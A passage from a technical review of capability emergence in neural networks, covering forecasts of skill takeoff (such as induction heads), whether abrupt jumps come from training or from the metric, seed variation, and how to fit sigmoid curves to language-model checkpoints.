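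They tested this on four benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true ones (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). In some cases, the forecast worked using models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold. Pretraining loss falls slowly with computation, so an error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in computation.

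This is a real forecast in that the fit used only models below the threshold. But the researchers chose tasks on which larger models had already succeeded, so they knew the answers while developing the method. They also extrapolated from fine-tuning sets, often of a few hundred examples or more, to a prompt with far fewer, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the trend continues. The forecast predicts how good a model must be, whereas the log-odds line predicts when a particular run will learn a skill.

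### Forecasting takeoff within a run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested forecasts of when individual training runs would develop induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the runs were trained after he had fixed the forecasting rule. Induction in a transformer depends on an earlier attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. His rule was to forecast induction when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10.

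Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs by takeoff time equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the takeoff as it happened. A measure can therefore correlate highly with takeoff time without giving useful warning.

Howe then fixed the forecast at 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and applied it to new runs. It was correct for all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. To check for false alarms, he also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them.

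The warning signal failed in a language designed to make the previous token useful for another reason. The head then formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction, producing a false alarm in each. Requiring an early sign of copying at the same time removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the networks that did learn induction. A precursor is safe to use alone only if nothing else in the data leads it to form.

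The fixed interval also failed when training speed changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and takeoff 2.27 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the takeoff time. Howe then committed to a new forecast, that takeoff would come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time, and it was correct for all five runs at an untested learning rate. The multiplicative model is also more consistent with a ratio than with a fixed interval, because changing the learning rate only stretches its time axis. The same is true of any model with this property, so the result does not support the logistic curve in particular, and the value of 84% remains unexplained.

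Public language models show the same order of events but cannot be used to test forecasts for individual runs. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token head had begun to form by 1.07 billion training tokens, when the models could barely copy. By the next checkpoint Howe examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens, copying had taken off in all five. That checkpoint is around step 1,000, before most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues found in the 6.9-billion-parameter model appeared. The later features probably refine an ability that the model already has.

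Howe's evidence covers one ability in small networks, with a precursor that earlier research had identified. His experiments on grokking show why that knowledge matters. A measure that required no knowledge of the mechanism seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test he had specified in advance. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses models' internal representations to predict learning curves for held-out tasks, but it also uses other tasks' scores from the same points in training, so it does not forecast ahead of time. For most abilities of a large model, researchers know neither the precursor nor how long before takeoff it appears, and they rarely have a set of comparable runs to learn this from.

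## Abruptness from training and abruptness from the measure

The choice of score affects both when a skill seems to take off and how suddenly it does so. Let q be a quantity that describes how well a network performs a skill, such as the skill strength R or the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Researchers often report some function of it, F(q), such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. A graph of F(q) can jump for two different reasons:

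- Under the training explanation, q itself stays flat for a long time and then rises.
- Under the measurement explanation, q improves steadily, and the function F turns this into a jump.

The multiplicative model illustrates the training explanation, because R itself has a plateau. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) illustrates the measurement explanation with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches a metre.

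### How a score can create a jump

The best-known case for the measurement explanation comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They questioned the claim of Wei and colleagues that some abilities appear unpredictably in larger models. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as

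loss = (N₀/N)^β

where N₀ and β are positive constants. The probability of a correct token is then p = e^(−loss), which climbs gradually towards 1. If an answer has n tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, the whole answer is correct with probability p^n. The expected number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p), which falls in proportion to the error rate.

With five tokens, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 lowers the expected number of wrong tokens from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The probability of a fully correct answer rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. A small test exaggerates the jump, because a model with a 0.2% success rate will probably get no answers right out of 100. Testing too few model sizes has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues had four sizes of GPT-3 available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

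They tested the argument on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored GPT-3's answers by accuracy, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

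Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the correct option receives the highest probability. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the options. They could also create jumps by changing the metric. The error of their image-reconstruction networks fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

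The GPT-3 result is strong evidence that the metric caused the abruptness on those two arithmetic tasks, because only the scoring changed. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because it is the share of reported jumps that appeared under two metrics, and doesn't show that those jumps would vanish under another metric. It also needs to be compared with how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, and say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

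### One logistic curve under several scores

The worked example for two parameters shows how much a score can change. Both parameters start at 0.1, with S = ηp = 1. The exact-match column assumes that a task has five independent steps and that R/S is the chance of getting each one right. This is only an illustration, since R is a coefficient and not a probability.

| Time T | Skill strength R/S | Remaining squared error | Exact match on five steps |
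|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.87 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.006 |
| 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 3.4 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.85 |

When the skill is half learned, exact match is only 3%. The next table lists the times at which each score reaches 5%, 50% and 95% of its final value, with the linear model for comparison. For squared error, the percentages measure the error's fall from 1, its value at R = 0.

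| Score | Multiplicative: 5% | 50% | 95% | Linear: 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.47 | 1.86 | 2.92 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| Skill strength | 0.83 | 2.30 | 3.77 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Exact match | 2.40 | 3.25 | 4.58 | 0.80 | 2.04 | 4.58 |

The multiplicative model's delay remains under both continuous scores, although progress appears somewhat earlier with squared error. Exact match postpones the visible start by another 1.57 units of time. In the linear model, the skill strength has no flat stretch, so the one seen under exact match comes entirely from the measure.

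Shrinking the starting weights lengthens the delay due to training without changing the delay due to the score. If both parameters start at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the plateau in R is much longer. The skill strength reaches 5% at T = 5.4 and exact match reaches 5% at T = 7.0, but exact match still adds a delay of 1.57 units.

A score can also hide a plateau. In the multiplicative model, the output on a skill is exactly R·g, so the output has the correct sign on every input when R is positive. If R starts positive, accuracy measured by sign is 100% from the first step, when R/S is still 0.01, and shows no emergence. If the two parameters start with opposite signs, accuracy does jump, but too early. With a = 0.1 and b = −0.09, it goes from 0% to 100% when R crosses zero at about T = 1.5, long before the midpoint at T = 5.3.

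Trained networks fall between these cases because their outputs also contain other patterns. If those patterns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of S/10, accuracy is already 69% at the skill's onset and 98% when R/S reaches 0.2. Accuracy on single answers can therefore rise earlier than skill strength, while exact match on several steps rises later.

### Two kinds of product

Both explanations involve multiplication, so they are easy to confuse. In the multiplicative model, the network multiplies the two parameters a and b, so a small value of a slows the learning of b. The exact-match score is the product of the success rates of several steps, which does not affect how fast the network learns any of them. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that an answer made of n independent parts, each correct with probability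 p, is entirely correct with probability p^n.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied products of success rates in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small, and the training data contained only four of the eight combinations. The researchers asked the model for a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties. They trained one classifier for each property and multiplied the three probabilities of a correct result. This product rose suddenly late in training, while the sum of progress on the three properties appeared to rise smoothly.

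They explain the shape with a simple formula. Suppose that a task needs n separate abilities, and that the network has a probability p of acquiring each missing one at any step. By step t, it has all of them with probability

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

For a single ability, this curve rises fastest at the start. With p = 0.01, it reaches 5% after 5 steps and 50% after 69. For five abilities, it reaches those levels after about 79 and 203 steps. The curve for five abilities has almost exactly the shape of the linear model's exact-match score, so it starts with a flat stretch even though no ability has a plateau. The time needed grows only logarithmically with n, and going from 5 to 50 abilities roughly doubles the time to 50%.

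In the diffusion experiment, the network became fairly reliable on two of the three properties first and learned the third, colour, well only near the end. When two factors are close to 1, the product mostly follows the third. The late rise in the product therefore reflects the late learning of colour as well as the multiplication. The additive score partly hid this delay, so a smooth average is not enough to show that the underlying skills improved smoothly.

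A jump caused by multiplying success rates can still matter in practice. As Windows on Theory points out, a long chain of reasoning may fail if any step is wrong, so exact match can be the right measure of usefulness. Researchers may also not know how to divide a task into steps before a model can do it, in which case they have no smoother score to extrapolate.

### Thresholds that survive a continuous score

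The main reply based on language models is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved from the outset as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics problems.

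For the examination questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. That probability also stayed flat at first and began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score improved even before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. A model that always answers A on four-option questions has a Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it uses no more information from the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows that the model is using the questions.

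They apply the same objection to the smooth LaMDA curves, arguing that only the largest model beat random guessing on the four tasks shown. This argument depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores. Their own evidence is stronger, but in it performance on the four datasets starts to climb gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss falls below 2.2. That threshold is specific to their training text and tokenizer.

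Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models using a continuous score based only on the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. Performance still rose sharply on MMLU and on arithmetic questions from BIG-Bench, but the jump disappeared on questions in Persian. The choice of metric therefore explains the abruptness on some tasks but not others.

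The arithmetic result need not contradict the smooth GPT-3 curves, because the scores measure different things. Edit distance gives partial credit for each correct token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. If the options are several tokens long, this product can rise abruptly while the token probabilities improve smoothly, as exact match can, even though it is a continuous score. This explanation does not apply to MMLU when the model answers with a single letter.

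Wu and Lo also found that a flat average can hide opposite trends. As models grew, performance on hard questions first worsened and then improved. On easy questions it improved, worsened, and improved again. These trends roughly cancelled out in the average until performance improved on both kinds of question. One hard question asked where heat "doesn't" flow, and small models tended to choose the answer that would be correct without the negation.

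Part of this pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They classified them as easy or hard by how well the smaller models did on them, then plotted the same models' results. If models become more confident with size before they become more accurate, performance will seem to improve on the questions they happen to guess right, which will look easy, and to get worse on the others, which will look hard. Sorting the questions with a separate set of models would test this.

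Predictability is a separate issue from abruptness. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five model families. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The Brier score did not restore it, because the correlation had already weakened when the score began to depend on the wrong options too. Forecasting a multiple-choice score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

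### Variation between random seeds

Most graphs of performance against model size show one trained model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. On one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs formed two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded.

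As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. On a related counting task, results jumped with size for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for another. The jump in a typical graph therefore reflects a real difference between two trained models, but the size at which it occurs is partly due to chance. There was also a real threshold at a much smaller size, where successful runs suddenly appeared once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, though most runs still failed.

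To rule out a measurement effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token of the answer, and the two clusters remained. They also found two clusters on MMLU with Qwen2.5, a language model with 500 million parameters. In each of 80 runs, they gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, then continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, which were also visible in the loss. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better.

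A score near zero is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The weaker runs had failed to produce valid multiple-choice answers, so much of the difference between the clusters was in whether the runs had learned the format. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that also links the jumps in MMLU scores with model size to the format. The jump can be genuine under a continuous score and still be weak evidence of when a model acquired the knowledge that the questions test.

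Abrupt training can produce two clusters of runs on its own. Suppose the midpoints of the runs' rises are spread evenly over a period ten times as long as one rise from 5% to 95%. If all the runs stop in the middle of that period, only about one in ten will be partway through the rise. The others will have learned almost all of the skill or almost none of it. The average over runs will rise slowly, even though each run rises quickly.

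However, not all of the failures Zhao and colleagues observed were runs that just needed more training. They trained the addition models until performance on the training data stopped improving. In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Most six-layer transformers applied the correct rule to new sentences, but some consistently applied the other one. A model of a single skill with one target cannot represent this outcome.

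### Jumps within one training run

Following one training run over time avoids confusing the effects of model size with luck. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a clear case from early work on induction heads. Researchers measured how much a model's loss falls when it has more earlier text to use. In models with more than one layer, this reduction rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A pass mark could not have created the jump, because the measure is a difference between two losses.

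Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps in Pythia in the probability of the correct next token, which stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. To test whether the attention patterns that appeared at the same time caused the rise, they copied the patterns of 16 attention heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the missing probability. They had chosen the 16 heads for their effect on the same example, so the recovery may be somewhat larger than an independent test would show. But the result still links the jump to a change inside the model, which changing the measure alone could not do.

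A more controlled experiment trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 parities, each of three bits. Its total loss had long plateaus and sudden drops, and each drop occurred when the network learned a single parity. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct bits from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. The measure was the same in both cases, so the plateaus came from training.

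*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, changed together during training. This makes it harder to attribute the change to any one measure's formula, although measures of the same text are not fully independent. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all, and leaves open which ones reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

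### The effect of a logarithmic axis

Researchers usually plot model size and computation on a logarithmic axis, which can make a curve without a plateau look as if it had one. On an ordinary time axis from 0 to 10, the linear model's skill strength passes 5% after 0.5% of the axis's width. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001 to 10, it stays below 5% for 43% of the width and then rises in an S-shape, because the logarithmic axis stretches out the earliest times, before any model can learn much.

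The logarithmic axis also makes the rise after a genuine plateau look even more abrupt. If both parameters in the multiplicative model start at 0.001, the rise from 5% to 95% takes up 29% of the ordinary axis but only 5% of the logarithmic one.

The ratio between the times at which a curve reaches 95% and 5% does not depend on how the time axis is scaled. For skill strength, this ratio is 58 in the linear model. In the multiplicative model, it is 4.6 when both parameters start at 0.1 and 1.5 when they start at 0.001. Scoring the linear model by exact match on five steps reduces its ratio to 5.7, close to the multiplicative model's 4.6 without exact match. It may therefore be impossible to tell from a single accuracy curve whether a skill had a short plateau or improved steadily under a strict score.

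### A practical test

A continuous score, graphed with the level of random guessing marked, helps separate the two explanations for a particular skill. For a task with several steps, it also helps to measure success on each step. Exact-match scoring explains the jump if the steps improve steadily while exact match jumps, but not if the steps also stay flat until the jump.

Checkpoints must also be close enough together to show the shape of the rise. Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. A skill that starts at a millionth of its target strength and has its onset at step 1,000 would reach 95% at about step 1,540 under the logistic formula. The whole rise would fit between two checkpoints and look instantaneous. If the onset came at step 50,000, the rise would last until about step 77,000, and 27 intervals would cover it. (Fitting a curve to such measurements requires further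 choices.)

Training with several seeds at each size shows whether a threshold depends on size or varies from run to run. If 30% of runs succeed at some size, a single run will probably fail, but ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one success. Plotting the runs separately keeps sudden rises visible, because an average over rises at different times looks smooth.

The last requirement is separate data for each skill. Kangaslahti and colleagues recommend following the loss on individual examples instead of the average over a dataset. Individual examples are noisy, so it helps to group them by a rule chosen before looking at the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds two checks: varying the prompt's wording and removing any worked examples. If the jump disappears without the worked examples, the model may have learned how to use examples at that point, not the skill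 the test was meant to measure.

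## Fitting sigmoid curves to language-model checkpoints

A language model's task score can be measured only at its saved checkpoints. A sigmoid fitted to those scores summarizes them with a midpoint, the time when the score has made half its rise, and a slope, which measures how abrupt the rise is. The multiplicative model makes predictions about both. Testing these predictions requires care because the fitted values also depend on the choice of score, the time axis and the spacing of the checkpoints.

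### From scores to a midpoint and a slope

Pass-or-fail scores add a delay of their own, so a continuous score, such as the probability of the correct answer, is the safer choice. The usual curve is

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−β(u − u₀)))

Here u is training time, measured in steps, tokens, or the logarithm of either. The midpoint is u₀, and β sets the steepness. The floor is the score of a model without the skill, for example 25% on questions with four options, and the ceiling is the score's final level. A program searches for the parameter values that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the scores.

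If the chance level is known, it is better to fix the curve's floor there than to estimate it from the data, as an early study shows. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted a method from research on children, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of all children say it. They trained four language models and measured how well each one predicted 611 common words at about 200 points in training. They scored each prediction by surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the word, so lower is better.

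For the word "for", one model's surprisal should have started at 14.9 bits, the level of random guessing, and its lowest value was 4.4 bits. But the fitted curve had an upper limit of 156,753.5 bits and a midpoint at 10^(−9.6) steps, far less than one training step. The data covered only the last part of the curve, so these two values were meaningless. Chang and Bergen instead used the time when the curve crossed halfway between random guessing and the lowest surprisal.

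Many of their curves also had more than one stage. Early in training, the models predicted words by overall frequency, regardless of context. For rare words such as "lollipop", this made the predictions worse than random guessing before they improved. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that learning curves level off near the surprisal expected from word frequency alone. This makes a single sigmoid unreliable, so the paper uses a double sigmoid, which has two rises. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) followed a million tokens in context through five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and at similar points in different runs. A single sigmoid can't fit the curve of a token that a model learns and later forgets.

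Every fit needs an estimate of its uncertainty. One method is to resample the test questions with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this a few hundred times. The spread of the fitted midpoints and slopes shows how much they depend on the choice of questions. It does not include variation between training runs, which takes several random seeds to measure.

Some researchers locate the rise without fitting a sigmoid. Liu and colleagues used fixed accuracy thresholds in their study of the order in which language models learn tasks. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three straight segments and takes the point where the first two meet. These methods give different times for the same curve. In the multiplicative model with a starting strength of a thousandth of the target, a line tangent to the curve at its midpoint would cross zero at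 71% of the midpoint time, when the true strength is already 12% of the target.

### The predicted slope and width

For a skill with starting constant c and midpoint time T_m, the logistic formula of Nam and colleagues can be written as

R/S = 1 / (1 + e^(c(1 − T/T_m)))

At the midpoint, R/S grows at a rate of c/(4T_m) per step. Multiplying by T_m gives a slope of c/4 per unit of natural log time. This slope depends only on c, so it is the same for all skills that start equally weak, whose curves differ only by a sideways shift on a logarithmic time axis. At the midpoint, 1% more training adds about c/4 percentage points to R/S.

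The width of the rise also depends only on c. The ratio of the 90% time to the 10% time has the same form as the ratio in the condition for stage-like training, with ln 9, or about 2.2, in place of ln 19:

(90% time) / (10% time) = (c + 2.2) / (c − 2.2)

The values below are calculations from the model, not measurements.

| Starting strength R(0)/S | c | Slope per unit of natural log time | 90% time divided by 10% time |
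|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 2.7 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.73 | 1.9 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 3.45 | 1.4 |

A skill that starts at a thousandth of its target makes most of its rise while the amount of training less than doubles. If a curve takes a tenfold increase in tokens to rise from 10% to 90%, c is only 2.7. A skill with that c would start at 6.4% of its target, above the 5% that defines onset, so it would have no plateau. Such a gradual rise is therefore hard to reconcile with a single skill that starts near zero and follows this formula.

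### Steps and log steps

A curve that is logistic in training steps is not logistic in the logarithm of steps. The next table compares the model's curve for c = 6.9 with a curve that is logistic in log steps and matches its midpoint and its slope at that point.

| Time as a share of the midpoint time | Logistic in steps | Logistic in log steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.007% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
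| 0.75 | 15% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 85% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 94% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The two curves never differ by more than 3.4 percentage points, and adjusting the second one's midpoint and slope would bring them closer. At half the midpoint time, the gap is 2.3% of the total rise. On a test where accuracy rises from 25% to 75%, that is 1.1 points, but with 1,000 questions the sampling error alone is about 1.4 points. Telling the two forms apart requires precise scores at the beginning and end of the rise, where a small error in the fitted floor or ceiling also distorts the comparison most.

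Either form can therefore give a usable midpoint. The fitted β in natural log time is only roughly c, because the fit also depends on points far from the midpoint. With base-10 logarithms, β is 2.3 times as large for the same curve.

### Accumulated learning rate as the clock

The logistic formula contains time only in the product ηT, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far replaces this product. A skill then follows a logistic curve in accumulated learning rate, whatever the schedule. (It would be logistic in log steps if the learning rate fell in proportion to 1/T, because the sum would then grow as the logarithm of T.)

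Plotting against steps or tokens distorts the slope. Per unit of natural log time, the slope becomes c/4 times the ratio of the current learning rate to the average learning rate so far. Language-model training usually starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. During a linear warm-up, the current rate is twice the average, so a skill with its midpoint there looks twice as steep. In a run whose learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, the ratio is two thirds at the halfway point and less than a fifth at 90% of the run, so a late skill looks much more gradual than an early one even if both have the same c.

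Measuring training time in tokens introduces another distortion if the batch size changes. Under gradient flow, a larger batch reduces the noise in each step but doesn't make the step longer, so doubling the batch size doubles the tokens per step without changing how much training time the step covers.

Adaptive optimizers cause a more serious problem. Under sign gradient descent, the extreme case of an adaptive optimizer, a and b both grow at a constant speed. If their product starts at a thousandth of the target, the 90% time is 3.2 times the 10% time, whereas the logistic formula gives 1.9. Putting 3.2 into that formula would give a starting strength of 1.5%, which is 15 times the true value. Most language models are trained with Adam, which is also adaptive, so a fitted slope does not convert directly into a starting strength.

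### Do later skills rise more slowly?

On a linear step axis, the model predicts that the width of a rise is proportional to its midpoint time, provided that the skills start equally weak and the learning rate is constant. Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on each token for a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on 300 billion tokens, and fitted a sigmoid in training steps to each token's loss. They let the fitted loss rise as well as fall, to allow for forgetting. They then sorted the tokens into 40 groups by midpoint and compared how fast the loss fell in each group. When they shifted the groups to a common midpoint, the curves nearly coincided without any stretching.

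The learning-rate schedule can't explain this, because it had a warm-up over the first 10% of training and no decay. By the model's formula, a token whose midpoint is at 90% of the run should take nearly six times as many steps to rise as one whose midpoint is at 20%.

A synthetic experiment by the same researchers gave a similar result. A small transformer learned modular arithmetic on expressions of ten different lengths, and the longer ones took longer to learn. The sharpness of the fitted curves varied between examples but showed no strong trend with learning time. If the curves' width grew in proportion to their midpoint time, the curve for an example learned ten times as late would be a tenth as sharp.

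Products of two parameters could still produce equal widths if late tokens grew at the same rate as early ones but started weaker, but the difference in starting strength would have to be enormous. If the token learned at 20% of the run started at 0.7% of its target, the token learned at 90% would have to start at less than a trillionth of its target. A more plausible explanation is that late skills start to develop only after others finish, and then take about as long as the earlier ones did, as in the Domino effect. Chang and colleagues also argue from their learning curves that some abilities depend on others that the model learns first. The evidence is against the simple prediction for width, but the optimizer was Adam, and Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid to extract the main drop from noisy data and don't claim that learning is exactly logistic.

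### Ten checkpoints of OLMo-2

Most published checkpoints are too sparse for such a comparison. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, fitted sigmoids to ten checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. As training proceeds, the model's internal activity comes to predict brain-imaging data from listeners better in the left half of the brain than in the right, and they wanted to know which of the model's abilities appears at the same time.

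They used the four-parameter formula given above, with u as the logarithm of the number of training tokens, and applied it to several kinds of test:

- BLiMP and Zorro, which check whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one
- similar pairs of correct and incorrect sums, and of well-formed and badly formed strings of brackets
- the grammatical quality of text that the model writes
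- GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test mathematics, science knowledge, common sense and the interpretation of pronouns

Grammatical ability appeared at around 10 billion tokens, together with the difference between the two halves of the brain. The quality of the model's own text rose between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Scores on the bracket task improved well before this, and scores on the tests of knowledge and reasoning improved later. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier plot the fitted midpoints and slopes against each other but do not list the values. They repeated the minimal-pair tests on Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, compared the curves directly, and found the same alignment.

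The midpoints are good enough for this purpose, but the slopes are much less certain. The ten checkpoints run from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, each with about 2.5 times as many as the last. In the multiplicative model with a constant learning rate, any skill that starts below 0.6% of its target would rise from 10% to 90% of it before the token count grew by a factor of 2.5. At most one checkpoint could then fall within that rise, and often none would. If none does, every sufficiently steep curve fits equally well, and the data give only a lower limit on the slope.

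Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier measured how closely two curves match by the straight-line distance between their points on the graph of midpoint and slope. This distance depends on the units. Switching from natural to base-10 logarithms shrinks differences in midpoint by a factor of 2.3 and enlarges differences in slope by the same factor, which could change which test appears closest. Comparing midpoints and slopes separately, each relative to its uncertainty, would avoid the problem.

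They also found that OLMo-2, which trained mostly on English, developed grammatical ability in French and Chinese later than in English, and more gradually on the logarithmic axis. The multiplicative model predicts the delay, because French and Chinese are rarer in the training data, but it predicts equal slopes for skills that start equally weak. The comparison is rough, since the three languages have different tests and each test combines many skills.

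A benchmark that combines many skills can have a shallow curve even if each skill emerges abruptly. BLiMP, for example, covers 67 grammatical patterns. Suppose that a test contains many skills, each with a starting strength of 0.1%, and that their midpoints are spread evenly on a log axis over a tenfold range of tokens. Each skill rises from 10% to 90% as the number of tokens grows by a factor of 1.9, but the average takes a factor of almost 7. Fitting the average as if it were one skill would give a starting strength of about 5%.

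### Skills that never take off

A flat curve has no midpoint to fit, yet a fitting program will usually return one. Even if the score has begun to rise by the last checkpoint, the fit is poorly determined, because the early part of a logistic curve is nearly exponential. With c = 6.9, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 10% later, at the same growth rate, leaves the early part almost unchanged. A researcher therefore can't tell from the data whether a skill will level off soon or become twice as strong. If other evidence fixes the ceiling, it may be possible to estimate a late midpoint. Otherwise, a researcher can report only that the midpoint lies beyond the end of training.

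Leaving out such skills biases the results toward those the model learned early enough for a curve to be fitted. The omitted share can be large. When Wang and colleagues compared learning times under two mixtures of arithmetic problems, only 5,955 of 10,000 test examples had their main drop in loss within the measured range in both runs. A study of frequency and learning time that drops the rest will tend to underestimate how long rare skills take. Statistical methods for censored data, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can include skills not yet learned by recording their learning times as "later than the last checkpoint".

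### Rival curves that fit equally well

Many formulas produce an S-shape, so a close fit is weak evidence for any one of them. The clearest comparison comes from a study of agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps with tools and feedback. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave five agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including software engineering, scientific analysis and formal proofs. The curves show how agents improve through experience with a task after pretraining, so they aren't direct evidence about checkpoints, but they raise the same problem of choosing a formula.

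The team averaged each agent's best score so far across the tasks and fitted five curves. The table's last column gives the typical error in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Curve | Process that would produce it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in log time | past progress makes further progress easier | 0.390 |
| Normal distribution in log time | a sweep through tasks whose difficulty is a product of many independent factors | 0.398 |
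| Gompertz curve in log time | growth that slows as the system matures | 0.402 |
| Weibull curve in ordinary time | in its simplest form, repeated independent attempts | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | a constant gain for each doubling of time | 0.717 |

The four S-curves represent quite different processes, but they differ in fit by at most 0.014 points. Even the straight line, which has one parameter fewer, misses by less than a point. The team concludes that the choice between the S-curves "cannot rest on fit". The first curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation for every agent over 12 hours, but it was fitted to the best score so far, which can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks removes most of the irregularity. Scores on individual tasks often had long plateaus and sudden jumps.

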